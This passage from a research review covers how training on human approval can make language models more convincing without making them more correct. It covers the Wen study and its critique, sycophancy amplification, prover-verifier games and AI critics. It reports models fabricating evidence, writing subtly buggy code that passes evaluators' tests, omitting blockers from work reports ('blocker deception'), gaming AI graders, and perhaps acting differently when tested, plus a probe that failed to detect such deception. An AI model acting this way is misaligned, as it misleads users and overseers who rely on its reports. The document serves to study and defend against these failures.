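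Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often marked wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, they mostly moved to 75% confidence, even though the pay scale favoured claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and were reluctant to call any program free of bugs.

### Ruling out careless evaluators

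To check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced these results, the researchers compared each evaluator's error rates on the two versions. The rate was higher after training for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and nine of the ten evaluators in programming. The average increase was statistically significant each time, though only just in programming (p = 0.049). If evaluators were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

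People put at least as much effort into the later outputs. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

### Training on true correctness

If flaws in the reward cause the problem, a reward without those flaws should avoid it. Wen and colleagues therefore retrained both models, rewarding them only for answering reading questions correctly or writing programs that passed every official test. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

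Correctness rose this time, which also suggests that the researchers' training method could improve a model when it rewarded the right behavior. The false positive rate rose much less than before. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, so a developer relying on approval would have missed the improvement.

The programming comparison is more informative than the reading one because its two rewards differed mainly in how many tests a program had to pass. When a program had to pass all of them, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the results better. In the reading task, the new reward was accurate but ignored the argument completely. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Some of the reduction in misleading answers could therefore have come from no longer rewarding arguments, rather than from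 rewarding the truth.

### Better arguments for the same wrong answer

One of the reading questions shows how an argument can improve while its conclusion stays wrong. The question was how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, and the correct answer was that hybrid journals make some articles free and charge for the rest. Both before and after training, the model instead chose the answer that hybrid journals use "green" open access and full journals use "gold".

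Before training, the model's argument undermined itself. The model described hybrid journals as a mixture of green and gold, and it mentioned the correct answer, that some of their articles are still behind a paywall. The evaluator rejected the argument, pointing out that if hybrid journals use both green and gold, that can't be the difference.

After training, the argument ran in a neat chain:

1. Hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article open access.
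2. They therefore use green open access.
3. Full journals publish only articles that authors have paid to make open access.
4. They therefore use gold open access.

The same fact, that authors pay, leads to "green" in one case and "gold" in the other, so it can't support either label. The sentence about paywalls is gone. The evaluator found the logic reasonable and was 75% confident, adding that complete certainty would require definitions of green and gold. This was the right doubt, but three minutes left little time to pursue it, and 75% confidence counted as approval.

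Invented evidence became more convincing too. On another question about open access, the model wrongly answered that redirecting funds would increase publishers' income. Before training, it gave only a vague argument about savings. Afterwards it quoted several economic estimates, and the evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. One of the figures can't be right as it stands, because if Australia's gain of $25.8 million a year were 0.03% of its economy, the whole economy would be worth $86 billion, when it was actually worth around a trillion. Even accurate estimates of the benefit to national economies would not show that publishers earn more.

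The model had also invented evidence before training, but evaluators often noticed that the evidence was irrelevant or made no sense. In other cases the model quoted the passage out of context. Checking such a quotation would confirm that the words were in the passage, and might make the wrong answer more believable.

These examples suggest why the false positive rate rose. Before training, a muddled argument was often a sign that the answer was wrong. Training removed much of the muddle without correcting the answers, so evaluators lost that cue.

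The examples illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is, and one of them fits it badly. In that example, about a passage criticising a study of librarians, the researchers present the trained model's argument as more consistent than the earlier one. But the trained model's argument lists the study's weaknesses, which supports the answer the model had rejected. The evaluator who agreed with the model gave a reason that also fits the rejected answer.

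### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

One programming problem describes a queue at a cinema. Tickets cost 25 roubles, and each customer has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money. The program has to determine whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give correct change.

The trained model's program counts the 25-rouble notes and ignores the 50s. This works for any queue without a 100-rouble note, because the only change anyone needs is a single 25. But a customer with a 100 needs 75 roubles in change, and the program usually checks only whether the clerk has at least one 25. If the first customer pays with a 25 and the second with a 100, the clerk has 25 roubles and owes 75, but the program prints "YES".

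The program passed all five tests that its evaluator wrote. A simple test with a queue of two people would have exposed the error, but the evaluator had to think of it.

The starting model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but the evaluator spotted a suspicious line straight away. When a customer pays with a 100, the line checks which notes the previous two customers used, even if the customer is first in the queue. Wen and colleagues say this would make the program crash, but in Python positions −1 and −2 mean the last two items in a list, so the program checks the last two customers in the queue instead. The evaluator was still right to reject the program, because the line gives the answer "YES" for a queue of 100, 25 and 25, although the clerk can't give change for the first note.

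Programmers often began by looking for lines like this one. The trained model's programs contained fewer of them, so evaluators had to understand the program or test it. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to understand, because they had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately) and more branches and loops to follow.

In a problem about rearranging a list of 1s and −1s, for example, the starting model put its main rule in a short function called "check", where the mistake was easy to find. The trained model's program used nested loops instead of such a function. Its evaluator turned to testing, and the program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program, which people had found easy to reject, passed 58.3% of the official tests.

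The trained model's wrong programs were not always further from working. Wen and colleagues give official test results for four pairs of wrong programs, and the trained model's program did better in two and worse in the other two.

In the programming task, evaluators were misled by success on a few simple tests rather than by polish. The programs became harder to read, which evaluators should have disliked according to research on fluency, but approval still rose. Passing simple tests is a sensible cue, and usually a better one than neat formatting, but the training had rewarded programs for passing exactly that kind of test.

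Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what evaluators would test. A simpler explanation is that a model rewarded for handling simple inputs gets better at handling them, including ones it has never seen, and most people test programs with simple inputs. The loss of readability is harder to explain, since the reward did not depend on readability.

### A detector that did not transfer

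If evaluators can't recognise a misleading output, a detector might find signs of it inside the model. One such detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a probe was very good at detecting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers deliberately trained to write such code whenever a certain trigger appeared.

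That probe was simple to build. The researchers gave the model two short texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other and measured how far the activations for a new piece of code pointed in the resulting direction. The probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

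Wen and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a small neural network and tried many settings. On the model they had trained themselves, even the best setting did little better than guessing. Picking the best of many attempts tends to make a detector look better than it is, so this type of probe failed fairly clearly.

They conclude that a method that detects deliberately planted behaviour may not detect behaviour that arises by accident. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has learned to produce two kinds of code, and its activations may reveal which kind it is writing, whereas a model that has simply made a mistake may have no internal sign that the answer is wrong. If so, a better probe of the same sort would not help. We can't tell from the experiment whether this is the reason.

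### Limits of the study

Wen and colleagues could measure correctness because reading questions and short programming puzzles have a single standard for it, unlike much of what people ask chatbots for. They expect their findings to extend to open-ended questions and ordinary software engineering, because people have the same weaknesses there, but they did not test this. Both models were also small and far weaker than the assistants people use now. A stronger model would get more of these questions right, leaving fewer wrong answers to approve, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to find.

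The study also can't show how much the time limit mattered, because every evaluator on a task had the same limit. Three minutes is longer than the minute or so that Wen and colleagues think many people spend on a chatbot vote, but it is short for a passage of several thousand words. The researchers didn't compare evaluators of different ability either, so it is unclear whether an expert programmer would have thought of the two-person queue.

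Evaluators worked alone, and the researchers disabled copying on the programming page so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. They asked evaluators only whether each output was right or wrong. Evaluators might be harder to mislead if they gave feedback on separate parts of an answer. The evaluator who wanted definitions of green and gold had found the weak step in the argument, but the researchers recorded only a 75% vote in the argument's favour.

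## Whether the 2024 result holds for ordinary training

Wen and colleagues presented their training as ordinary RLHF. While reproducing the results for a planned follow-up study that would replace human feedback with AI feedback, Chandna and colleagues found flaws in the code that make the training look far from standard. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong the incentive is in normal training.

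### A reading test without most of the text

Each reading question offered two answers, A and B. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They also found that the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions before any reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues had not known about this preference for B. If the right answers are evenly split between A and B, a model that always picks the same letter is right half the time, and training can improve only its arguments.

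The model probably defaulted to one letter because it saw so little of the text. The code kept only about a tenth of the average passage, roughly the first 480 tokens, although Llama 2 can read about 4,100. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged the shortened version insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, which developers set aside to check progress. GPT-4o answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so it could at least do the task.

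These figures limit how much the model could learn. Suppose it was right whenever the shortened passage settled the question, and guessed otherwise. Its accuracy on the validation questions would be

0.136 + 0.864 × 0.5 ≈ 57%.

Partial clues could raise this a little, because GPT-4o checked whether the shortened passage answered the question unambiguously. The original model scored about 52% before reinforcement learning and about 50% after.

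The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the passage, so it couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on past judgments without the passages, so it learned what convincing answers and arguments tend to look like. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, making arguments sound better was almost the only way to earn more reward.

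### Shortened programming problems

The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which truncated about 35% of them according to one passage of the critique and roughly 30% according to another. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens.

The limit on output might explain why the trained model's programs became harder to read, even though the reward did not encourage this. A program cut off by the limit will usually fail its tests, so training could favor dense code without helper functions. Chandna and colleagues also suggest that a model given only part of the problem may write complicated code to cover cases the missing text might mention.

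Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result. Another reason for doubt is that when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing every official test, correctness rose and the false positive rate rose much less. If that run had the same length limits, as seems likely, the limits can't explain the difference in results between the two rewards.

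### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. With the original code they got the original training pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes:

1. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters that can read 128,000 tokens.
2. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model.
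3. They had the policy reason before choosing an answer, where the original had it answer first and then argue. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions, and both sets of instructions now said that a checker would compare quotations with the story.

Accuracy now rose to over 70%, and the model used both letters about equally. Chandna and colleagues report a rise from 36% to 70% during training in one place and from 49% to 72% in another. The 36% is worse than guessing, probably because the model sometimes ran out of space before reaching an answer. If so, part of the larger rise came from learning to finish, and the smaller rise is the fairer measure.

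To see how much the full passages had contributed, they ran an ablation that kept the newer model and instructions but went back to giving the policy shortened passages and the reward model none.

| | Original setup | Ablation | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 |
| Text the policy sees | Opening only | Opening only | Full passage |
| Text the reward model sees | None | None | Full passage |
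| Order of the output | Answer, then argument | Reasoning, then answer | Reasoning, then answer |
| Accuracy after training | About 50% | Near chance | Over 70% |
| Reward up while accuracy falls | Yes | No | No |

Access to the passage clearly mattered for accuracy, which stayed near chance without it. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared in the ablation even though the passages were still cut, so the critique's summary goes too far in attributing the pattern entirely to the missing text. The older model or the older instructions must also have contributed, unless the difference was due to random variation.

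Chandna and colleagues did not test the model and the instructions separately, partly because each run with full passages took eight high-end processors about three days. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, since it would depend on a particular model or on the wording of the task. That criticism is fair, but it differs from the claim that the model had no access to the story.

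The ablation also looks less reassuring under a broader definition of reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues count it only when accuracy falls as the reward rises. In the ablation, the reward seems to have risen too, while accuracy barely changed. A model that earns more reward for its arguments without being right more often is close to what Wen and colleagues worried about. In the original setup, accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. Two equally accurate models would often differ by that much on a test of 1,000 questions, so the two setups may be more alike than the last row of the table suggests.

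Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, which could have shown whether the arguments in the ablation had become more misleading. In their most encouraging result, the model with full passages was wrong less often, but its remaining errors might have become harder to spot. Suppose that evaluators accepted 47% of its wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as with the general reward in the original experiment. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers they accepted would fall from about 24 per 100 questions to about 20, so users would be slightly better off overall despite being worse at spotting errors.

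### The original researchers' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement published with the critique. They say the flaws in the rewards were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is poor. They did not prompt the model to deceive people, train it on examples of deception or directly reward deception. In their view, intention is a matter of degree, and an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional.

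This is a reasonable defence of the word "unintended", because a developer who overlooked the same flaws could end up with a misleading model without wanting one. But the 2024 paper also claimed that the behaviour arises from standard practices. The reply instead calls the experiment a "model organism", a system that researchers set up to display a problem so that they can study it. Such an experiment can show that a problem is possible, but not how often it happens when nobody has set it up.

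On the shortened passages, Wen and colleagues point out that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have no choice. Such cuts do little harm unless the missing text matters, and in this study it usually did. A developer with a length limit could pick shorter passages, and would probably discover the problem by reading a few of the shortened examples. Llama 2 could also have read over eight times as much text as the code allowed.

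Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They cite earlier research in which human judges couldn't read the whole text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations and, in some versions, a debater arguing the other side. The comparison with rushed readers also isn't quite right, because the evaluators in the 2024 experiment could at least search the passage for a quotation. The reward model was therefore easier to fool than the people it stood in for.

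Wanting to imitate rushed judges also doesn't explain why the policy had to answer without most of the text. The paper mentioned neither restriction, so readers couldn't take them into account.

### What remains of the human results

The critique does not call the evaluators' judgments into question. Evaluators who could read the passage accepted the same wrong answers more often when the arguments for those answers came from the trained model, even though the reward used in training was computed without the passage. This is still good evidence that a model can become more convincing to hurried readers without becoming more correct.

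It is much less clear whether standard training would produce such arguments, and how much more misleading they would be. Chandna and colleagues think the flaws probably inflated the effect in the reading task. That seems right, because the flaws made the truth hard for the policy to learn and impossible for the reward model to check. Measuring how much they inflated it would require showing evaluators the outputs of a model trained on full passages.

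The flaws do resemble some ordinary situations. A user may forget to attach a document, a search may fail, or a question may have no known answer. In those cases a good assistant would say what it is missing. The reading task didn't allow that, because the model had to choose A or B. If raters in normal training can't tell an answer that admits a gap from a poor answer, they may still reward models for hiding the gap.

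### How training amplifies a small bias

Reward models can also favour wrong answers when the code is complete. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Agreement is another cue that can make a wrong answer attractive.

They start from the policy that RLHF would reach if the optimisation worked perfectly:

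new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × r) / Z.

Here r is the answer's reward, β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common if it tends to go with a higher e^(β × r) among the answers the model already gives.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits their votes will score agreeing answers higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20 × β). The table shows the result for two models that agreed with false beliefs 30% and 1% of the time before training.

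| Strength of training (β) | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, from 30% | Agreement, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 76% | 7% |

A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model. A model that almost never agreed with false beliefs changes much less in absolute terms. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly vanishes when a model remains confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

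Counting votes isn't always enough to tell which way the reward will lean, because the formula works with log-odds. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because the agreement is dangerous. The agreeing answer wins about 54% of all votes. But its average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09,

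so the reward leans slightly towards correction on average. The average is also a reliable guide only when β is small. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh it.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

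They then sampled several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement with the mistake more common on questions where agreement earned a higher reward, and rarer on the others. Training on approval can therefore push a model towards the truth or away from it, depending on the question. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than its earlier version.

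The mathematics assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which real training doesn't have. The experiments also measure how often models agree with mistakes, not whether readers notice. But the theorem about amplification applies to any feature of an answer, so it also covers a confident tone or many citations. It holds whether or not the text is cut off, provided the reward favours the feature and the model sometimes produces it.

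Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy depends partly on who rates the answers. People who rate answers to their own requests may reward agreement with their misconceptions, which an independent rater is less likely to share. If so, ratings from a chatbot's users would produce more sycophancy than ratings from paid annotators.

### Evidence from released models

The conjecture affects how to interpret the evidence from commercial products. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that deployed models have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users, not from the annotators used in standard RLHF. If users and annotators reward different things, a problem with one kind of training may be weak evidence of a problem with the other.

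In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's accounts, which attribute this to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. This is evidence that a leading developer can release an overly agreeable model even without the flaws in the 2024 experiment. It is weaker evidence for hidden errors, because many users recognised the flattery.

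A more recent case is closer to the problem of judging partial work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". A report that doesn't mention a missing file makes the work look more finished than it is, and someone who reads only the report can't tell. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

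Training on approval might cause such omissions, since a rater may prefer a report of success to one of a problem. But the test results don't establish a cause. OpenAI also says the new models use fewer tokens, and a model that has learned to be brief might leave out warnings as well as padding. Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so the models can often report an obstacle when told to. Inability is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they leave obstacles out.

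AI graders could reinforce the problem if they reward the same appearances as people do. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement.

Tests may also become a poorer guide to how models behave in real work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects this to happen, and therefore reads unchanged scores as a sign that actual behaviour is getting worse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, it may fail to mention obstacles more often in ordinary use than OpenAI's figures suggest.

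## Remedies that have been tested: checkable solutions, AI critics and later feedback

When people reward work that only looks right, their votes can be corrected afterwards, as style control does, but this removes the effect of only those cues that someone has thought to measure. Asking people to consider whether a claim is true when they first see it seems to help mainly if they already know something relevant. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the work, the help evaluators get and when they judge it. These remedies have worked in some experiments, but most still depend on the judgment of a person who can be misled.

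### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, showed that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make solutions checkable. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. It solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with little time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking those from a less heavily trained model.

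The proposed remedy is a game between a strong model, called the prover, and a much weaker one, called the verifier. In the main experiment, the prover had about a thousand times as much computing power behind its initial training. Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions to other problems. A prompt tells it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
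3. A helpful solution earns a high reward if it is correct and the verifier gives it a high score. A sneaky one earns a high reward if it is *wrong* and the verifier gives it a high score.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

In ordinary RLHF, a policy can keep exploiting the same weakness in a reward model. In this method, a trick that fools the verifier becomes a labelled example of a wrong solution, so it is less likely to work in the next round. This is like showing the reviewer of the 100 drafts polished drafts marked as unsound until the reviewer stops approving drafts for their polish.

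The verifier can still learn to use surface cues. By the end of the first round, the helpful and sneaky solutions differed so much in style that a very small model could tell them apart almost perfectly. A verifier could do well by recognising the sneaky style, without checking any mathematics.

This problem faded in later rounds, but only when the reward put convincing the verifier first. Under that reward, any solution that scored below average lost a point, even if it was correct. When Kirchner and colleagues put correctness first instead, the two styles stayed distinct and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

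### How well people could check the solutions

The researchers then had 75 people judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Source of the solutions | Problems solved | How well people checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Fewest | Well |
| Model rewarded only for correctness | Most | Nearly twice as many errors |
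| Helpful prover after the last round | About halfway between | As well as for the starting model |

People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. This is encouraging because the training used no human ratings of legibility. Making solutions checkable for a small model also made them easier for people to check.

People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study of ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may explain the decline.

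The sneaky prover's mistakes did become subtler, though. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36, which anyone who knows the times tables can spot. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication is correct, so the reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

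Two correct solutions to the same problem show how legibility differs from ease of reading. The starting model's solution gave Shawna's age as 3² = 9 and her father's as 9 × 5 = 45. It is short, but it doesn't explain why Aliya's age should be squared, which works only because her age happens to equal the number it should be multiplied by. The final helpful solution restates the relevant fact from the question for each person and then does one multiplication. It is duller to read, but a reader can check every line against the question.

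### The cost in correctness

OpenAI reports that the helpful prover achieved only half of the improvement that came from rewarding correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. An invented example shows why it matters. The correctness-only model solves 90 problems in 100, and the helpful prover solves 70. People misjudge 40% of illegible solutions and 20% of legible ones. The last column shows what would happen if making solutions legible did not reduce the number of problems solved.

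| Per 100 solutions | Correctness only | Helpful prover | Legible at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 54 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Right solutions rejected | 36 | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 6 | 24 | 8 |

People judge 80% of the helpful prover's solutions correctly, compared with 60% of the correctness-only model's. But they accept slightly more wrong solutions from the helpful prover, because it makes more mistakes. On these figures, most of the benefit of legibility would depend on reducing those extra mistakes.

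Kirchner and colleagues suggest doing this by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to rewrite the solution legibly. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this idea with a second model, a "translator", that must keep the original answer while making the solution checkable. A faithful translation should also make any mistake in the original easier to find.

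Prover-verifier training makes mistakes easier to see in solutions that look right but are wrong. However, it needs problems with known answers, and a two-year plan or a new design has no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues tested the method only on school mathematics. They hope that a model trained this way would also write checkable work in subjects without answer keys, but they did not test this.

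Making a solution checkable doesn't make people check it. A person reading a clearly numbered proof may still skip the step that matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research on verifying AI answers either uses verification to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

### AI critics

An AI critic can direct the reader to a faulty step. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to comment on code written by ChatGPT. This training could have recreated the original problem if raters had rewarded critiques for sounding expert. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them before ranking critiques of it, so each contractor knew of at least one real error that a good critique should mention.

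CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims tended to include both more real bugs and more false ones.

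Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than the unassisted ones.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The difference probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and some raters may have believed critiques that were wrong.

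McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help lead to better models. They warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

### When the help becomes another cue

One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this bias persists with new AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

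*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of help lead people to rely on AI too much. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individuals working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it judged only 60.5% correctly, and people did better.

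The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives people's accuracy on those 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

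Seeing everything helped participants most when the AI was right, but it also led them to accept the AI's mistakes, even though they had read several warnings that the output could be misleading. As a result, their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. People can check a quotation for themselves instead of adopting the conclusion of an explained verdict.

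By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Even quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence levels, made raters less accurate than they were without help. A critic that helps novice reviewers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

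The best result came from dividing the work between the AI and people. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and several people with access to the quotations voted on the rest. Together they judged 91.3% of all the sentences correctly, more than the AI did alone.

People may follow an AI's suggestion even when they see an alternative. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

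Arguments for both sides also have mixed effects. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions, each with two possible answers, about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually right. Their final answers were 71% accurate, better than they had managed alone but worse than the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's original answer.

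Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. They also moved less towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and their final probabilities had worse Brier scores. Reading arguments for both sides may therefore make people more sceptical in general without helping them much to tell when scepticism is justified.

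In a second study, researching a model's long answers online made participants more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. People who expect an answer to be right may search for support and find it, so giving them time to check does not ensure that they check critically.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people correcting labels that an AI had filled in. Participants who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors uncorrected. Those with a less favourable view changed more correct labels, but were still more accurate overall.

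AI critics may also make reviewers agree for the wrong reason. In a very small test described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who saw the same AI critique of a paper gave it scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have clarified the paper's merits, but it could equally be that all four reviewers anchored on its opinion, so an editor can't tell from the closer agreement alone whether the scores are more accurate.

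AI critics help with errors that people miss because they lack time or knowledge, but people still have to judge whether to believe a critique. The critique is also partial work, and a confident explanation can make a false alarm or a mistaken reassurance more convincing.

### Feedback after the consequences

Another remedy is to delay the rating until people can see how things turned out. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly predicting its results, and a model can get a higher rating by making that prediction too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

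Their main test used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see the products' features but the customer can't. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's actual benefit as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays £400 when a suitable product costs £300 scores 0.75.

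A language model played the customers and rated the chatbot during training. It gave immediate feedback straight after the conversation, and hindsight feedback only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Satisfaction rose during training with immediate feedback, while actual benefit fell. In one example, the chatbot trained with immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight feedback said that none of the options had it.

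The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated them before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable. Buyers could also return the product, which measured regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
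| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People advised by the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, although the two chatbots look equally good in the first row alone. Their first impressions also did not correlate significantly with their actual benefit, whereas those of people advised by the hindsight-trained chatbot did. Changing the reward made satisfaction a more valid cue, even though the raters were no better at spotting false claims.

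Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort a prediction that doesn't depend on what it said. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a product will break, the rating will be less accurate, but the chatbot can't get a better rating by making false claims about the product.

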